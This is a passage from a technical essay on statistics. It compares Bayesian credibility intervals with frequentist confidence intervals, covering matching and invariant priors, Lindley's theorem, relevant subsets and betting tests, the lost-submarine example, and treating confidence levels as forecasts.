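The child draws one cookie and names the jar in which that kind is most common. He is right for 70 of the 100 cookies in each jar, so the coverage is 70% for every jar. His sister gives the jars equal prior probabilities. Each row adds up to 100, so the numbers in the row are her posterior probabilities as percentages, and the jar she names has 70% credibility after every cookie. If they both name the two most likely jars, coverage is 90% for every jar and credibility is 90% after every cookie.

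The agreement requires a symmetric prior as well as symmetric jars. If she gives jar A a prior probability of 40% and the others 20% each, the most likely jar for each of the four kinds of cookie is still A, B, C and D respectively, so the coverage is still 70% for every jar. But the credibility is 82%, 58%, 65% and 69% when the named jar is A, B, C and D respectively.

### A normal mean with a flat prior

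For a normal mean, shifts along a line take the place of moving from one jar to the next. The density of a measurement x with standard error s is proportional to exp(−(x−θ)²/2s²). For a fixed θ, this is a bell curve in x, centred at θ. For a fixed x, it is the same bell curve in θ, centred at x. A flat prior multiplies the curve by a constant, so the posterior is normal with mean x and standard deviation s, and the 95% credibility interval is

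x ± 1.96 s.

This is also the 95% confidence interval we built from acceptance regions. For the laboratory whose 25 measurements averaged 103, both intervals go from 99.08 to 106.92.

A flat prior on the whole line is improper, and the averaging identity does not apply because its weights have an infinite total. A proper prior can't be flat everywhere, so it favours some values and pulls the intervals towards them. Suppose we measure θ once, with a standard error of 1, and use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. The coverage of the 95% credibility interval is 95.1% at θ = 3, 94.1% at θ = 30 and 83% at θ = 100. Widening the prior moves the shortfall farther from 0. In the limit of a flat prior, the coverage is 95% at every θ.

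Without the identity, the average coverage need not equal the credibility. Fraser (2011), in *Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?*, considers a normal measurement of a quantity θ known to be at least zero, as when physicists look for a signal above a known background. The prior is flat from zero upwards. The 90% lower limit is the value with 90% of the posterior above it, so it is always greater than zero. If θ is zero, θ is never above the limit, and the coverage is zero. The coverage, computed numerically, is 33% at θ = 0.1, 84% at 0.5 and 89% at 1. It is below 90% for every θ, although the credibility is exactly 90% after every measurement. A proper prior could not give coverage below 90% for every θ, because the average coverage under that prior would have to be 90%.

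### Changes of scale, and the right-invariant prior

A flat prior does not always make the two intervals coincide. Suppose a machine part lasts x hours, where x is exponentially distributed with unknown mean θ. The ratio x/θ has the same distribution for every θ and lies between 0.0253 and 3.689 with 95% probability. If the part lasts 10 hours, the 95% confidence interval for θ therefore runs from 10/3.689 = 2.7 to 10/0.0253 = 395 hours.

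To match this, we need a prior that is flat in the logarithm of θ, because multiplying θ by a constant shifts its logarithm. Under this prior, which is proportional to 1/θ, the posterior distribution of x/θ is the same exponential distribution as before, so the credibility interval is also 2.7 to 395. A prior that is flat in θ itself doesn't work, because after one observation the posterior has an infinite total.

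The general rule covers models in which transforming an observation, for example by shifting it or changing its units, gives an observation from the same model with a different parameter value. Buehler (1979), in *Fiducial Inference*, explains that if each parameter value corresponds to exactly one transformation, there is a prior whose posterior probabilities match confidence levels. This prior, called the right-invariant or right Haar prior, is flat for shifts and proportional to 1/θ for changes of scale. It is usually improper, but Buehler notes that it is proper for distributions on a circle or a sphere. The symmetric jars are like four points on a circle, which is why a proper prior with equal weights worked.

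The distinction between right-invariant and left-invariant priors matters when the transformations include both shifts and changes of scale, as they do for a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and unknown standard deviation σ. The right-invariant prior is proportional to 1/σ and gives the usual interval based on Student's t distribution. The left-invariant prior, which combines the transformations in the opposite order, is proportional to 1/σ². With two measurements, 9 and 11, the 1/σ prior gives a 95% interval for μ of −2.7 to 22.7. The 1/σ² prior gives a much narrower interval, 7.0 to 13.0, but that procedure has only 80% coverage. Bayarri and Berger describe the right-invariant prior as standard for problems of this kind, which include ordinary linear regression with normal errors.

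### Lindley's theorem

These examples suggest that exact agreement requires some kind of shift. For one parameter, Dennis Lindley proved that it does.

For a given set of data, the upper confidence limit for θ rises with the confidence level, so we can treat the level at which the limit reaches a value of θ as the cumulative probability of that value. Ronald Fisher proposed a distribution of this kind in 1930 and called it the fiducial distribution. For a normal mean, it is the posterior under a flat prior. Lindley (1958), in *Fiducial Distributions and Bayes' Theorem*, considered a single observation x, or a summary x that contains all of a larger sample's information about θ. He showed that the fiducial distribution is a posterior under some prior if and only if x can be re-expressed as u and θ as τ so that changing τ only shifts the distribution of u.

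Comparing two densities shows why. Let F(x, θ) be the probability of an observation no larger than x, and suppose that F falls as θ rises.

1. The density formed from the confidence limits is −∂F/∂θ.
2. The posterior density is π(θ) × ∂F/∂x ÷ m(x), where π is the prior and m(x) is the overall density of x.
3. If the two are equal for every x and θ, then (−∂F/∂θ) ÷ (∂F/∂x) = π(θ)/m(x).

The left-hand side of step 3 is the rate at which a fixed percentile of x moves as θ increases, and it must equal a function of θ divided by a function of x. We can then replace θ with τ, where dτ/dθ = π(θ), and x with u, where du/dx = m(x). Every percentile now moves one unit of u for each unit of τ, so F depends only on u − τ. Changing τ therefore only shifts the distribution of u, and the prior is flat in τ.

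Lindley gave an example in which this fails, with density θ²(x+1)e^(−θx)/(θ+1) for x above zero. Here the percentiles fall as θ rises, at the rate x/(θ(1+θ)) × (1 + θ + 1/(1+x)). We can't write this rate as a function of θ times a function of x, because the last factor adds a term in θ to a term in x. The distribution formed from the confidence limits is therefore not a posterior under any prior. Buehler points out that, as a result, using the distribution from one observation as the prior for the next gives a different answer from using both observations together.

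The theorem applies to limits at all levels at once, so a prior can still match at a single level, as the one with half its weight on 5% and half on 95% does. Welch and Peers (1963), in *On Formulae for Confidence Points Based on Integrals of Weighted Likelihoods*, make the same distinction. They expect that one can usually find a weight function if it may change with the level, but warn that the resulting limits might not rise steadily with the level. They also extend the exact agreement to shift problems in which no single summary contains all the information.

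### Large samples

Most problems can't be rewritten as shift problems, but many behave like one when there is enough data. For example, the analyst whose prior for a normal mean had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 got 95% intervals that covered θ = 3 only 41% of the time after one measurement. Coverage at θ = 3 rises to 86.5% with 10 measurements, 94.1% with 100, and 94.9% with 1,000. Her prior carries as much weight as one measurement, so its influence fades as measurements accumulate.

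The Bernstein–von Mises theorem, named after two mathematicians, generalizes this. In large samples the posterior is approximately normal, centred on the best-fitting value of θ, and its standard deviation is the standard error of that best-fitting value. The best-fitting value itself varies around the true θ with the same standard error. Credibility and confidence intervals therefore converge on the same end points. The usual conditions are these:

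- The model is correct, and different parameter values give different distributions of the data.
- The number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow.
- The probability of the data changes smoothly with θ, and every observation adds some information about it.
- The true value is inside the range of possible values and not at its edge.
- The prior density is continuous and above zero near the true value.

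Fraser's lower limit at θ = 0 breaks the condition about edges. More measurements don't help, since the limit is always above zero.

Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published a famous example in 1948 that breaks the condition about the number of parameters. A laboratory measures each of n objects twice. Each object has its own unknown mean, and all the measurements have the same unknown error variance σ², so each new object adds two measurements and one parameter. Bayarri and Berger work through the example with a prior proportional to 1/σⁿ⁺¹. This prior comes from a rule that Jeffreys proposed, which was for a long time the most common default. As n grows, the posterior for the variance concentrates on σ²/2, half the true value.

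We calculate from their formulas that the 95% credibility interval for σ² covers the true value 48% of the time with 10 objects and about 1.5% of the time with 50. Adding objects narrows the interval and makes it less likely to contain the true value. A prior proportional to 1/σ gives exactly 95% coverage in the same problem for any number of objects.

Agreement can be worse when the unknown is a whole curve. Wasserman (2011), in *Frasian Inference*, considers estimating a distribution function from a sample. A simple confidence band has guaranteed coverage, but the usual Bayesian band has a minimum coverage of zero in general. For a related problem with infinitely many normal means, he thinks existing results suggest that no matching prior exists, though he knows of no definitive proof.

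### The Jeffreys prior and one-sided limits

When the conditions do hold, the choice of prior can affect how quickly the two kinds of interval converge. Welch and Peers showed this for one-sided limits on a single parameter. With an ordinary smooth prior, the difference between a limit's coverage and its stated level shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, but with one particular prior it shrinks like 1/n.

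The Jeffreys prior for a single parameter θ is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information I(θ), which measures how sharply one observation distinguishes θ from nearby values. For a large number n of observations, the standard error of the best-fitting value is about 1/√(nI(θ)), so it usually changes with θ. We can stretch the scale of θ by different amounts in different places so that the standard error is about the same everywhere. On the new scale, changing the parameter does little more than shift the distribution of the estimate, so a flat prior is suitable. That flat prior is the Jeffreys prior on the original scale.

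Suppose machine parts have exponential lifetimes with mean θ. The information about θ is 1/θ² per observation, so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/θ. Credible intervals under this prior have exact coverage because taking logarithms turns a change of scale into a shift. For comparison, the table shows the coverage of the 95% upper limit for θ under a flat prior.

| Parts tested | Coverage, flat prior | Coverage, Jeffreys prior |
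|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.8% | 95% |
| 100 | 96.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95.3% | 95% |

The flat prior favours large values of θ too much, so its upper and lower limits are both too high. With 10 parts, the 95% lower limit has a coverage of only 91.0%. The 90% interval between the two limits has a coverage of 88.8%, because the errors at the two ends nearly cancel. Two-sided coverage can therefore be close to 90% even under a mediocre prior, so one-sided coverage is a more demanding test of the prior.

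Priors chosen in this way are called matching priors. Welch and Peers also showed that in general no prior removes the remaining error of order 1/n, unless the prior changes with the level of the limit. They refused to interpret their weights as prior probabilities, and wrote that their limits were Bayesian in form "mathematically, although not logically".

### A proportion

For a proportion θ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1. After three successes in ten trials, the 95% equal-tailed credible interval under this prior is 0.09 to 0.61. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval, which has at least 95% coverage for every θ, is 0.07 to 0.65.

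The interval for 50 trials whose coverage fell to 88.4% at θ = 0.049 was a version of the Jeffreys interval. Bayarri and Berger took its coverage graph from the 2001 study of binomial intervals by Brown, Cai and DasGupta. Coverage is low there because 0.049 is just above the upper end of the interval for no successes, a result that occurs 8% of the time at that θ. The original Jeffreys interval has zero coverage at θ = 0 and θ = 1, because it always leaves 2.5% of the posterior beyond each end and so never includes 0 or 1. Brown and colleagues therefore extended the interval to 0 after no successes and to 1 after 50 successes. This raises the coverage at those two values to 100% and the credibility of the extended intervals to 97.5%.

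Jeffreys priors also work well for a quantity that combines several proportions. Bayarri and Berger describe a simulation of a medical test in which the unknown is the probability that a patient with a positive result has the disease. This probability depends on how common the disease is and on how often the test is positive in people with and without it. Each of these three proportions was estimated from a sample of 20. In three settings, the 95% credibility intervals had coverages of 94.4%, 95.3% and 94.8%. Intervals from a standard method based on log-odds had coverages of 96.9%, 99.8% and 95.6% and were wider on average.

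### One prior for each question

A prior can give the stated coverage for every parameter separately and still fail for a combination of them. Suppose we measure 100 unrelated quantities once each, with a standard error of 1, and use a flat prior for all of them. The credibility interval for each quantity then has exactly its stated coverage, but the interval for the sum of their squares can have the wrong coverage.

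If all 100 quantities are equal to 1, this sum is 100. The squares of the measurements add up to about 200, because each measurement's error contributes 1 on average. The posterior adds another 1 for each quantity, so it is centred near 300, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 240 to 365. The interval would reach down to 100 only if the squares of the measurements added up to less than about 34, more than six standard deviations below their average, so the coverage is practically zero. Buehler credits Charles Stein with showing, in 1959, that discrepancies of this kind can be arbitrarily large.

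Fraser's paper has a version with only two quantities, where the parameter of interest is the distance of the point (θ₁, θ₂) from the origin. The posterior under a flat prior always puts this distance too high, so its lower limits have less than their stated coverage. When the true distance is 5, a 50% lower limit covers it about 42% of the time. Fraser attributes the error to curvature, since points at the same distance lie on a circle, not a straight line.

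If we instead choose a prior that is flat in the distance from the origin, the interval for the distance, or for the sum of squares, has nearly the right coverage, but the coverage of the other intervals gets worse. With the 100 quantities, this prior would pull each measurement about halfway to zero, much as the prior behind the interval x/2 ± 1.386 did.

Bayarri and Berger accept this and recommend reference priors, which are designed to let the data contribute as much as possible and usually depend on the parameter of interest. They write that without that dependence, Bayesian methods typically can't achieve the best frequentist performance. This is a reasonable way to produce intervals, but it is awkward as an account of belief, because a person's opinion about 100 quantities should not depend on which question someone asks about them.

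### Is a posterior only approximate confidence?

Fraser concluded that a posterior from a conventional prior is "quick and dirty confidence". He argued that Bayes' rule guarantees a real probability distribution for θ given the data only if the prior is itself a real distribution. If the prior is a mathematical convenience, the only source of probability is the sampling model, which confidence limits use directly. In shift problems the posterior has good coverage because it equals the confidence distribution. Elsewhere it is an approximation that can be poor. He called it "misrepresentation" to describe a number as a probability when it doesn't even approximate confidence. Lindley had instead concluded from the same theorem that the confidence argument was at fault.

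Fraser did not object to priors that describe a real source of parameter values. In his *Rejoinder* (2011), he imagined an oracle who knows the true value every time a method is applied. The oracle would find that confidence limits are right as often as stated, and would find the same for posterior limits only if the true values happened to follow the prior.

The comments by Robert, by Singh and Xie, and by Zhang appeared in 2011 under the title *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"*. Robert replied that credibility intervals were never meant to guarantee coverage, so lacking it is not a flaw. He thought that the agreement in shift problems was a coincidence and that the two methods usually disagree only slightly. He was also satisfied with the posterior for a quantity that can't be negative, since it takes that constraint into account. Singh and Xie also called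 the exact agreement a coincidence and thought it debatable whether Bayesians should worry about departures from it.

Wasserman sided with Fraser. He had already answered Robert's kind of defence with a short play in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective* (2006). In it, a physicist loses his Nobel prize when later measurements show that only 3% of his thousands of 95% intervals were right, and his statistician protests that he guaranteed coherence, not coverage. The play is an effective argument against offering such intervals as a record of reliability. However, it requires priors that are badly wrong across thousands of problems, which the matching priors above are designed to prevent.

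Zhang accepted that confidence distributions have the right coverage but objected that they can give needlessly large sets. In his example, θ is either 0 or 1, and the measurement is normal around θ, with a large standard deviation if θ is 0 and a small one if θ is 1. With standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, a measurement of 1 is about 100 times as probable under θ = 1 as under θ = 0. The 95% confidence set from Fraser's method nevertheless includes both values, because the method tests each value separately and a measurement of 1 is not unusual when θ is 0. When θ is 1, the sets from Fraser's method contain 1.95 values on average, while those from another 95% confidence procedure that Zhang constructed contain about 1.00.

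With equal prior probabilities, the 95% credibility sets contain about 1.07 values on average when θ is 1, and their coverage is at least 98.6% for both values of θ. In this example, the posterior gives better confidence sets than the confidence distribution it supposedly approximates. Fraser did not dispute the example in his reply. He agreed that statisticians need to justify the quantity from which they derive confidence limits, but doubted that the criteria should be called optimality.

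## What can be said about the one interval you have?

The laboratory that averaged 25 measurements got a 95% confidence interval from 99.08 to 106.92. Its staff will want to know whether there is a 95% chance that θ lies between those two numbers. Someone with a flat prior can say yes. But a confidence procedure needs no prior, and without one it is unclear whether the 95% applies to a single interval.

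### Neyman's refusal

In 1937 Neyman denied that the calculated limits enclose the true value θ with the stated probability, because under his definition that probability can only be zero or one. In a 1941 paper quoted by Morey and colleagues, he added that acting as if θ were between the limits does not involve believing that it is. The blog post *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024) similarly says that confidence statements concern repeated sampling and are in general not true of a particular interval. A reader replied that insisting on repeated sampling is counterproductive in practice, when someone has a single sample.

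Lee (2026), in *Either a Confidence Interval Covers, or It Doesn't (Or Does It?)*, objects that nobody follows Neyman's rule elsewhere. Suppose a patient tests positive for flu. The test detects 75% of cases and wrongly flags 2% of people without flu, and 10% of patients like her have flu. The probability that she has flu is 0.075/(0.075 + 0.018) = 81%. Although she already either has flu or doesn't, her doctor would be foolish to ignore the 81%.

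This shows that we can give a probability to something already settled, but not that the probability should be the confidence level, because the 81% depends on the prior, which is that 10% of such patients have flu. If only 1% did, the same result would imply 27%. The confidence level is more like the test's error rates, which the doctor can't quote as the patient's chance of having flu.

A more serious difficulty is that the data may contain information about whether the interval has succeeded.

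### The lost submarine

Morey and colleagues show this with an example adapted from older statistical papers. A 10-metre submarine has lost contact with its support ship. Its rescue hatch is exactly in the middle, at an unknown position θ, and the rescuers have one chance to drop a line to it. They see two bubbles, which rise independently from random points along the hull, so each is within 5 metres of the hatch.

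Let x̄ be the midpoint between the bubbles and d the distance between them. The hatch must be within 5 metres of both bubbles, so it lies in the range x̄ ± (5 − d/2). Every position in that range fits the data equally well. Four statisticians on board each propose a 50% confidence procedure:

| Procedure | Interval |
|---|---|
| Sampling distribution of the mean | x̄ ± (5 − 5/√2), or x̄ ± 1.46 |
| Bubble to bubble | x̄ ± d/2 |
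| Most powerful | x̄ ± d/2 if d is below 5, otherwise x̄ ± (5 − d/2) |
| Flat prior | x̄ ± ½(5 − d/2) |

The sampling-distribution interval has 50% coverage because the midpoint between the bubbles is within 1.46 metres of the hatch half the time. The bubble-to-bubble interval has 50% coverage because the bubbles are on opposite sides of the hatch half the time. Bubbles at least 5 metres apart are certain to be on opposite sides. In that case, the most powerful procedure removes positions that are too far from one of the bubbles to be the hatch's. This procedure includes false positions less often than the other three, which is what Neyman wanted from a good interval. The flat-prior interval is the middle half of the possible range.

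Among pairs of bubbles a distance d apart, the midpoint x̄ is equally likely to be anywhere within 5 − d/2 of the hatch. An interval x̄ ± w therefore contains the hatch with probability w/(5 − d/2), or 100% if w is larger than 5 − d/2. For bubbles half a metre apart, this probability is 1.46/4.75 = 31% for the sampling-distribution interval and 0.25/4.75 = 5% for the most powerful one.

| Distance between bubbles | Width of possible range | Sampling distribution | Most powerful | Flat prior |
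|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 9.5 m | 31% | 5% | 50% |
| 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 39% | 33% | 50% |
| 5 m | 5 m | 59% | 100% | 50% |
| 9 m | 1 m | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Each of these percentages is a *conditional coverage*, meaning the coverage among samples that share some feature, here the distance d. The most powerful procedure's interval always contains the true value when the bubbles are at least 5 metres apart, which happens in 25% of samples. It contains the true value in one third of the remaining 75%, so its overall coverage is 25% + 25% = 50%.

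It can also give the same interval for very different data. Bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres and bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres both give the interval from 1 to 1.5. That interval has a 5% chance of containing the hatch with the first pair of bubbles and is certain to contain it with the second. The narrow width therefore doesn't show that the hatch's position is known precisely, since the first pair leaves 9.5 metres of possible positions.

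If we gave every one of these intervals a 50% probability, we would contradict ourselves. For bubbles at 1 and 1.5, the most powerful interval lies inside the sampling-distribution interval (−0.21 to 2.71), which lies inside the flat-prior interval (−1.13 to 3.63). If all three had a 50% probability, the hatch would have zero probability of being in the gaps between them. Neyman used a similar argument with nested intervals in 1941 to explain why nobody should read confidence levels this way. The conditional figures of 5%, 31% and 50% avoid this contradiction.

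### Relevant subsets and bets

The rescuers can tell whether two bubbles are less than 2 metres apart without knowing where the submarine is. Among pairs that close, the interval from the most powerful procedure contains the hatch only 11% of the time, for every value of θ. A class of pairs like this is called a *relevant subset*. Pairs at least 5 metres apart form another, in which the coverage is above the stated level.

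The idea goes back to Ronald Fisher. Casella's *Conditional Inference from Confidence Sets* quotes his view that a probability statement requires that nobody can recognise a subset of cases with a different probability. In 1959 Robert Buehler turned this into a test based on betting. A statistician publishes an interval with its level and must accept bets at the matching odds. An opponent, who has seen the data but doesn't know θ, decides whether to bet and on which side. An opponent who bets against a 50% interval collects 50p if it misses and pays 50p if it covers. If she bets against it whenever the bubbles are less than 2 metres apart, she gains 39p per bet on average, wherever the submarine is.

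G. K. Robinson made the definitions systematic in the 1970s, including in *Conditional Properties of Statistical Procedures* (1979). Let γ(x) be the level the statistician states after observing x. Let k(x) be the opponent's stake, from −1 for a full bet against the interval to +1 for a full bet on it. As Casella gives the definition, the betting rule is *relevant* if there is some ε above zero for which

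E[(Z − γ(X)) k(X)] > ε E|k(X)| for every θ,

where Z is 1 if the interval contains θ and 0 if it doesn't. The left side is the opponent's average gain, and the right side is a fixed share of her average stake. If the inequality holds only with ε equal to zero, the rule is *semirelevant*. Her average gain is then positive for every θ but may shrink towards nothing for some values.

The cookie jars show how demanding this test is. Chipless cookies are a relevant subset for the brother's procedure, because every jar contains some and his empty set is always wrong. Three-chip cookies are not a relevant subset, even though his set {B} has a credibility of only 41% after a three-chip cookie if the jars are equally likely. The set is always right when the jar is B, so an opponent who bet against it would lose in that case.

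Casella reports that no semirelevant rule exists if the statistician always quotes the credibility of the set under a proper prior. This is because, after any observation, the opponent's expected gain under the posterior is k(x) times the difference between the credibility and the stated level. That difference is zero, so her gain averaged over the prior is also zero and can't be positive for every θ.

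This protection is limited. Bayesia's sets pass the test even though they cover B jars only 20% of the time, because an opponent who profits from them on type-B days has to lose on other days. The proof also doesn't extend to improper priors. With the prior that is flat from zero upwards, Fraser's 90% lower limit covered θ less than 90% of the time at every θ, so an opponent who always bet against it would gain on average whatever θ was.

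### Student's t interval

Scientists use Student's t interval for a normal mean when they have to estimate the standard deviation σ from the same data. Morey and colleagues describe a professor and a PhD student who split 50 participants at random into two halves and analyse one each. The student gets 52 ± 2 and the professor 53 ± 4. The student wants to give her estimate more weight because her interval is narrower. But the average of all 50 participants is 52.5, which weights the two estimates equally. Her interval is narrower because the standard deviation in her half happened to be lower.

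The estimate of σ also affects coverage. With 25 measurements, the 95% interval covers the mean 90% of the time when the estimate is 20% below σ, and 99% of the time when it is 20% above. The analyst doesn't know σ, so she can get only a hint of which case she is in.

Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, extended a result that Buehler and Feddersen found for a 50% interval from two measurements. Brown considered only samples whose average is close to a reference value, compared with the sample's spread. The reference value, such as zero, is chosen before seeing the data. Brown proved that, for every level and sample size, coverage among these samples is above the stated level by at least a fixed margin, whatever the true mean and standard deviation.

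For two measurements, the 50% t interval runs from one to the other. Brown's class contains the samples whose average is no farther from the reference value than 1.21 times the distance between the measurements. Coverage within this class is at least two thirds. For a 95% interval, the class is much wider, and coverage within it is at least 97.4%.

If the true mean is near the reference value, the class leaves out samples whose average is far from the true mean. If the true mean is far from the reference value, a sample's average can be close to the reference value, relative to the sample's spread, only when that spread is unusually large, which makes the interval wide.

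The analyst must choose the reference value before seeing the data. Suppose the measurements are 9 and 11. Their average is 10, and the class includes reference values within 2.41 of it, so 12 is close enough but zero is not. If she could choose after seeing the data, she could always find a suitable value and claim two-thirds coverage for every interval, even though the procedure's intervals contain the true value only half the time.

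In the samples outside Brown's class, coverage is below the stated level for every mean and standard deviation. An opponent can therefore gain by betting against those intervals, but her gain shrinks towards zero as the true mean moves away from the reference value, because nearly every sample is then outside the class. Robinson (1976), in *Properties of Students t and of the Behrens-Fisher Solution*, proved that no bet against the t interval gains by a fixed margin everywhere. According to Casella, Robinson concluded that a good procedure should have no relevant bets against it, but that ruling out semirelevant ones as well asks too much. The t interval meets that standard, and its stated level is, if anything, too low. Brown doubted that his result would lead to any useful new procedure.

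Fraser (1977), in *Confidence, Posterior Probability, and the Buehler Example*, rejected this use of betting. He proposed a "balanced" version of the game, in which Buehler and Feddersen's strategies face large losses, and concluded that their example did not count against confidence levels.

A procedure can also mislead people without having a relevant subset. Suppose a researcher measures θ with a known standard error of 1, and publishes the interval x ± 1.96 only if it excludes zero. The coverage of the published intervals is zero if θ is 0, 84% if θ is 1, 95% if θ is 2 and 97% if θ is 3. The opponent who bets against them loses on average if θ is 3, so the published samples are not a relevant subset. Still, in papers about small effects, far fewer than 95% of the published intervals would contain the true value.

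### Three failure times

Jaynes (1976), in *Confidence Intervals vs Bayesian Intervals*, used a manufacturing problem as part of a wider attack on confidence methods. A chemical protects a device from failure for an unknown time θ. Once the chemical runs out, the remaining time to failure is exponentially distributed with a mean of one hour. Three devices fail after 12, 14 and 16 hours. The task is to estimate θ, which can't be more than 12 hours because one device had failed by then.

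One confidence procedure uses the average failure time, x̄, which is 14 hours here. The distribution of x̄ − θ is the same for every θ, so we can build an interval from it as we did for the normal mean. Jaynes gave this 90% interval as roughly 12.1 to 13.8 hours, and solving again for the shortest such interval gives 12.17 to 13.85. Every value in either interval is impossible, because θ cannot be later than the first failure, at 12 hours. With a flat prior, the posterior density is proportional to e^(3θ) up to 12 hours and zero after that. The shortest 90% credibility interval runs from 11.23 to 12 hours, a width of ln(10)/3 = 0.77 hours.

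The confidence procedure has 90% coverage overall, but its conditional coverage depends on how long after the first failure the other two occur, added together. The coverage is 97% when this total is 2 hours, 77% when it is 4 and 38% when it is 5. Above 5.48 hours, the whole interval lies beyond the first failure, and the coverage is zero. Jaynes's data have a total of 2 + 4 = 6 hours, so they fall in this relevant subset, which contains 2.7% of samples.

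A frequentist can reply that the average is the wrong summary. The first failure time contains all the information about θ, the time the chemical ran out. The wait from θ to the first of three failures is exponential with a mean of 1/3 hour, so it is shorter than 0.77 hours 90% of the time. This gives a 90% confidence interval of 11.23 to 12, the same as the Bayesian interval. Its coverage is exactly 90% for every θ and every value of the total delay, because the first failure time is independent of the later delays. It is also less than half as wide as the interval based on the average.

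The reply works against this example, which shows only that some valid confidence procedures are bad. Neyman already knew that coverage was not enough, and he preferred procedures that exclude false values, which here would mean using the first failure time. The submarine example is harder to answer, because the procedure that best excludes false values has the worst conditional coverage when the bubbles are close together.

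### Conditioning on how informative the data are

Suppose a laboratory tosses a coin to choose between two instruments, one with a standard error of 1 and the other with a standard error of 10. The interval x ± 16.45 has 95% coverage overall, because it covers θ almost always with the precise instrument and 90% of the time with the less precise one. But the staff know which instrument they used, so it would be odd for them to quote 95%, or to report such a wide interval after a precise measurement.

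Fisher's solution was to calculate probabilities only among samples that share the feature determining how precise the data are. This feature should be an *ancillary* statistic, meaning that its distribution does not depend on θ, so it contains no information about θ by itself. The choice of instrument and the distance between the bubbles are both ancillary. Bayarri and Berger include this conditional frequentist approach in their account of how frequentists and Bayesians can learn from each other.

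For the submarine, a frequentist who conditions on the distance d between the bubbles quotes 5%, 31% and 50% for the three nested intervals. A Bayesian with a flat prior gives the same figures as credibilities, because the two distributions have the same shape and width. Given d, the midpoint is uniformly distributed over a range of 10 − d metres centred on the hatch, and the flat-prior posterior for the hatch is uniform over a range of the same size centred on the midpoint. The frequentist gets these numbers without assigning a probability to θ. Hooper (1984), in *A Conditional Property of Invariant Confidence and Prediction Regions*, proved a general result for problems with this kind of symmetry. A region that respects the symmetry is safe from the strongest kind of bet if and only if its level is its coverage given the features that the symmetry leaves unchanged. Moving the submarine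 changes the midpoint but not d, so the level should be the coverage given d.

An interval with 50% coverage at every distance also has 50% coverage overall, so this approach keeps Neyman's guarantee. But the flat-prior interval is 3.33 metres wide on average, compared with 2.5 metres for the most powerful interval. A rescue service that cared only about average width and overall coverage would choose the most powerful procedure and accept that it almost always fails when the bubbles are close together.

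Fisher also used this reasoning against a method that Bernard Welch had proposed for comparing two means when the variances may differ. In 1956 he showed that, among samples whose two estimated variances are equal, Welch's method rejects a true hypothesis of equal means more often than its stated rate, whatever the true variances are. Robinson reported in 1976 that the rival Behrens–Fisher intervals, which Fisher favoured, always have coverage above the stated level.

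The weakness of conditioning is that somebody has to choose the feature. Conditioning on an ancillary feature works well in the submarine and instrument examples, but many models have no obvious feature to use, and Casella finds no general method for choosing one in Fisher's work. He also describes an example by Debabrata Basu, who eventually adopted Bayesian methods, in which Fisher's rule gives a "totally unacceptable" class of samples for comparison. Conditioning on too much makes the probabilities useless. If we condition on all the data without a prior, the probability that the interval contains the parameter is again zero or one. Morey and colleagues know of only two general ways to avoid contradictions from relevant subsets. One is to refuse, as Neyman did, to give a single interval a probability, and the other is to use a prior and condition on all the data.

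Bruce Lindsay suggested in 1988 that statisticians report both the overall and the conditional level for an interval. Casella thought this sensible but doubted that it would catch on, since users probably prefer a single number.

### The stated level as a forecast

Lee (2026), in *Confidence as Forecast*, asks what number we should give if someone is going to score our prediction that an interval covers θ. Let Z be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let q be our forecast. The Brier score is (Z − q)², and lower is better. If the procedure's coverage is p, the average score is

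p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

which is lowest when q = p. The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that we get the best average score by forecasting the true probability, and Lee's argument works for any strictly proper rule. The best constant forecast for a 95% interval is therefore 95%.

Neyman advised stating that the interval contains θ. Lee treats this statement as a forecast of 100% and finds that its average score is always worse than that of a forecast equal to the confidence level. For a 50% interval, the average score is 0.5 for a forecast of 100% and 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, where lower is better. For a 95% interval, the two scores are nearly equal, at 0.05 and 0.0475. Neyman would probably have answered that he was recommending an action, not a forecast.

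The forecast can improve if some feature of the data affects the coverage. Lee proves that if the conditional coverage given that feature is the same function for every θ, then this conditional coverage is the best forecast based on it. In his simulations of the submarine, forecasts that used the width of the bubble-to-bubble interval scored 0.117 on average, and forecasts that used the width of the most powerful interval scored 0.170. (Exact calculation gives 0.114 and 0.167.)

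The second forecast does worse because the same width can come from bubbles that are close together or far apart. Suppose the most powerful procedure gives the interval from 1 to 1.5. If we know only the procedure, the best forecast is 50%. If we know only that the interval is half a metre wide, it is 10%. This is because 95% of such intervals come from bubbles that are close together and contain the true value 5.3% of the time, while the other 5% come from bubbles that are far apart and always contain it. If we know that the bubbles were at 1 and 1.5, the best forecast is 5.3%. Each figure is a correct long-run frequency for its class of intervals, and forecasts based on more information score better on average.

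This is a sensible way for a frequentist to talk about one interval, but Lee's argument for using the stated level as the default depends on assumptions that often fail.

He assumes that the coverage is exactly the stated level at every θ, which is untrue for most problems with counts. The gardener's 80% procedure covers at least 81.9% of the time for every kind of packet, so a forecast of 81.9% has a better average score than a forecast of 80%, whatever the packet is.

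Student's t interval is a counterexample to his further claim that, when no feature has the same conditional coverage for every θ, any varying forecast will do better than the stated level for some values of θ and worse for others. For two measurements at the 50% level, the forecast can be raised to two thirds within Brown's class and left at 50% otherwise. Coverage in that class is always at least two thirds, so the average score there improves by at least 1/36, whatever the mean and standard deviation, and the score elsewhere stays the same. Goutis and Casella (1992), in *Increasing the Confidence in Student's t Interval*, constructed a forecast of this sort that is always higher than the stated level and is closer on average to the outcome, counted as 1 if the interval covers the mean and 0 if it doesn't.

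The improvement is small at the levels people use. At 95% with two measurements, Brown's bound raises the forecast only to 97.4%, and the stated level is conservative. So the default is a good approximation for the t interval, though not the best possible forecast.

Lee's default holds up in some problems. Casella cites a result of Brown and Hwang for the interval x ± c, where x is a single observation and θ only shifts its distribution. Among reports that do not overstate the coverage on average, none does at least as well as the constant level for every θ and better for some.

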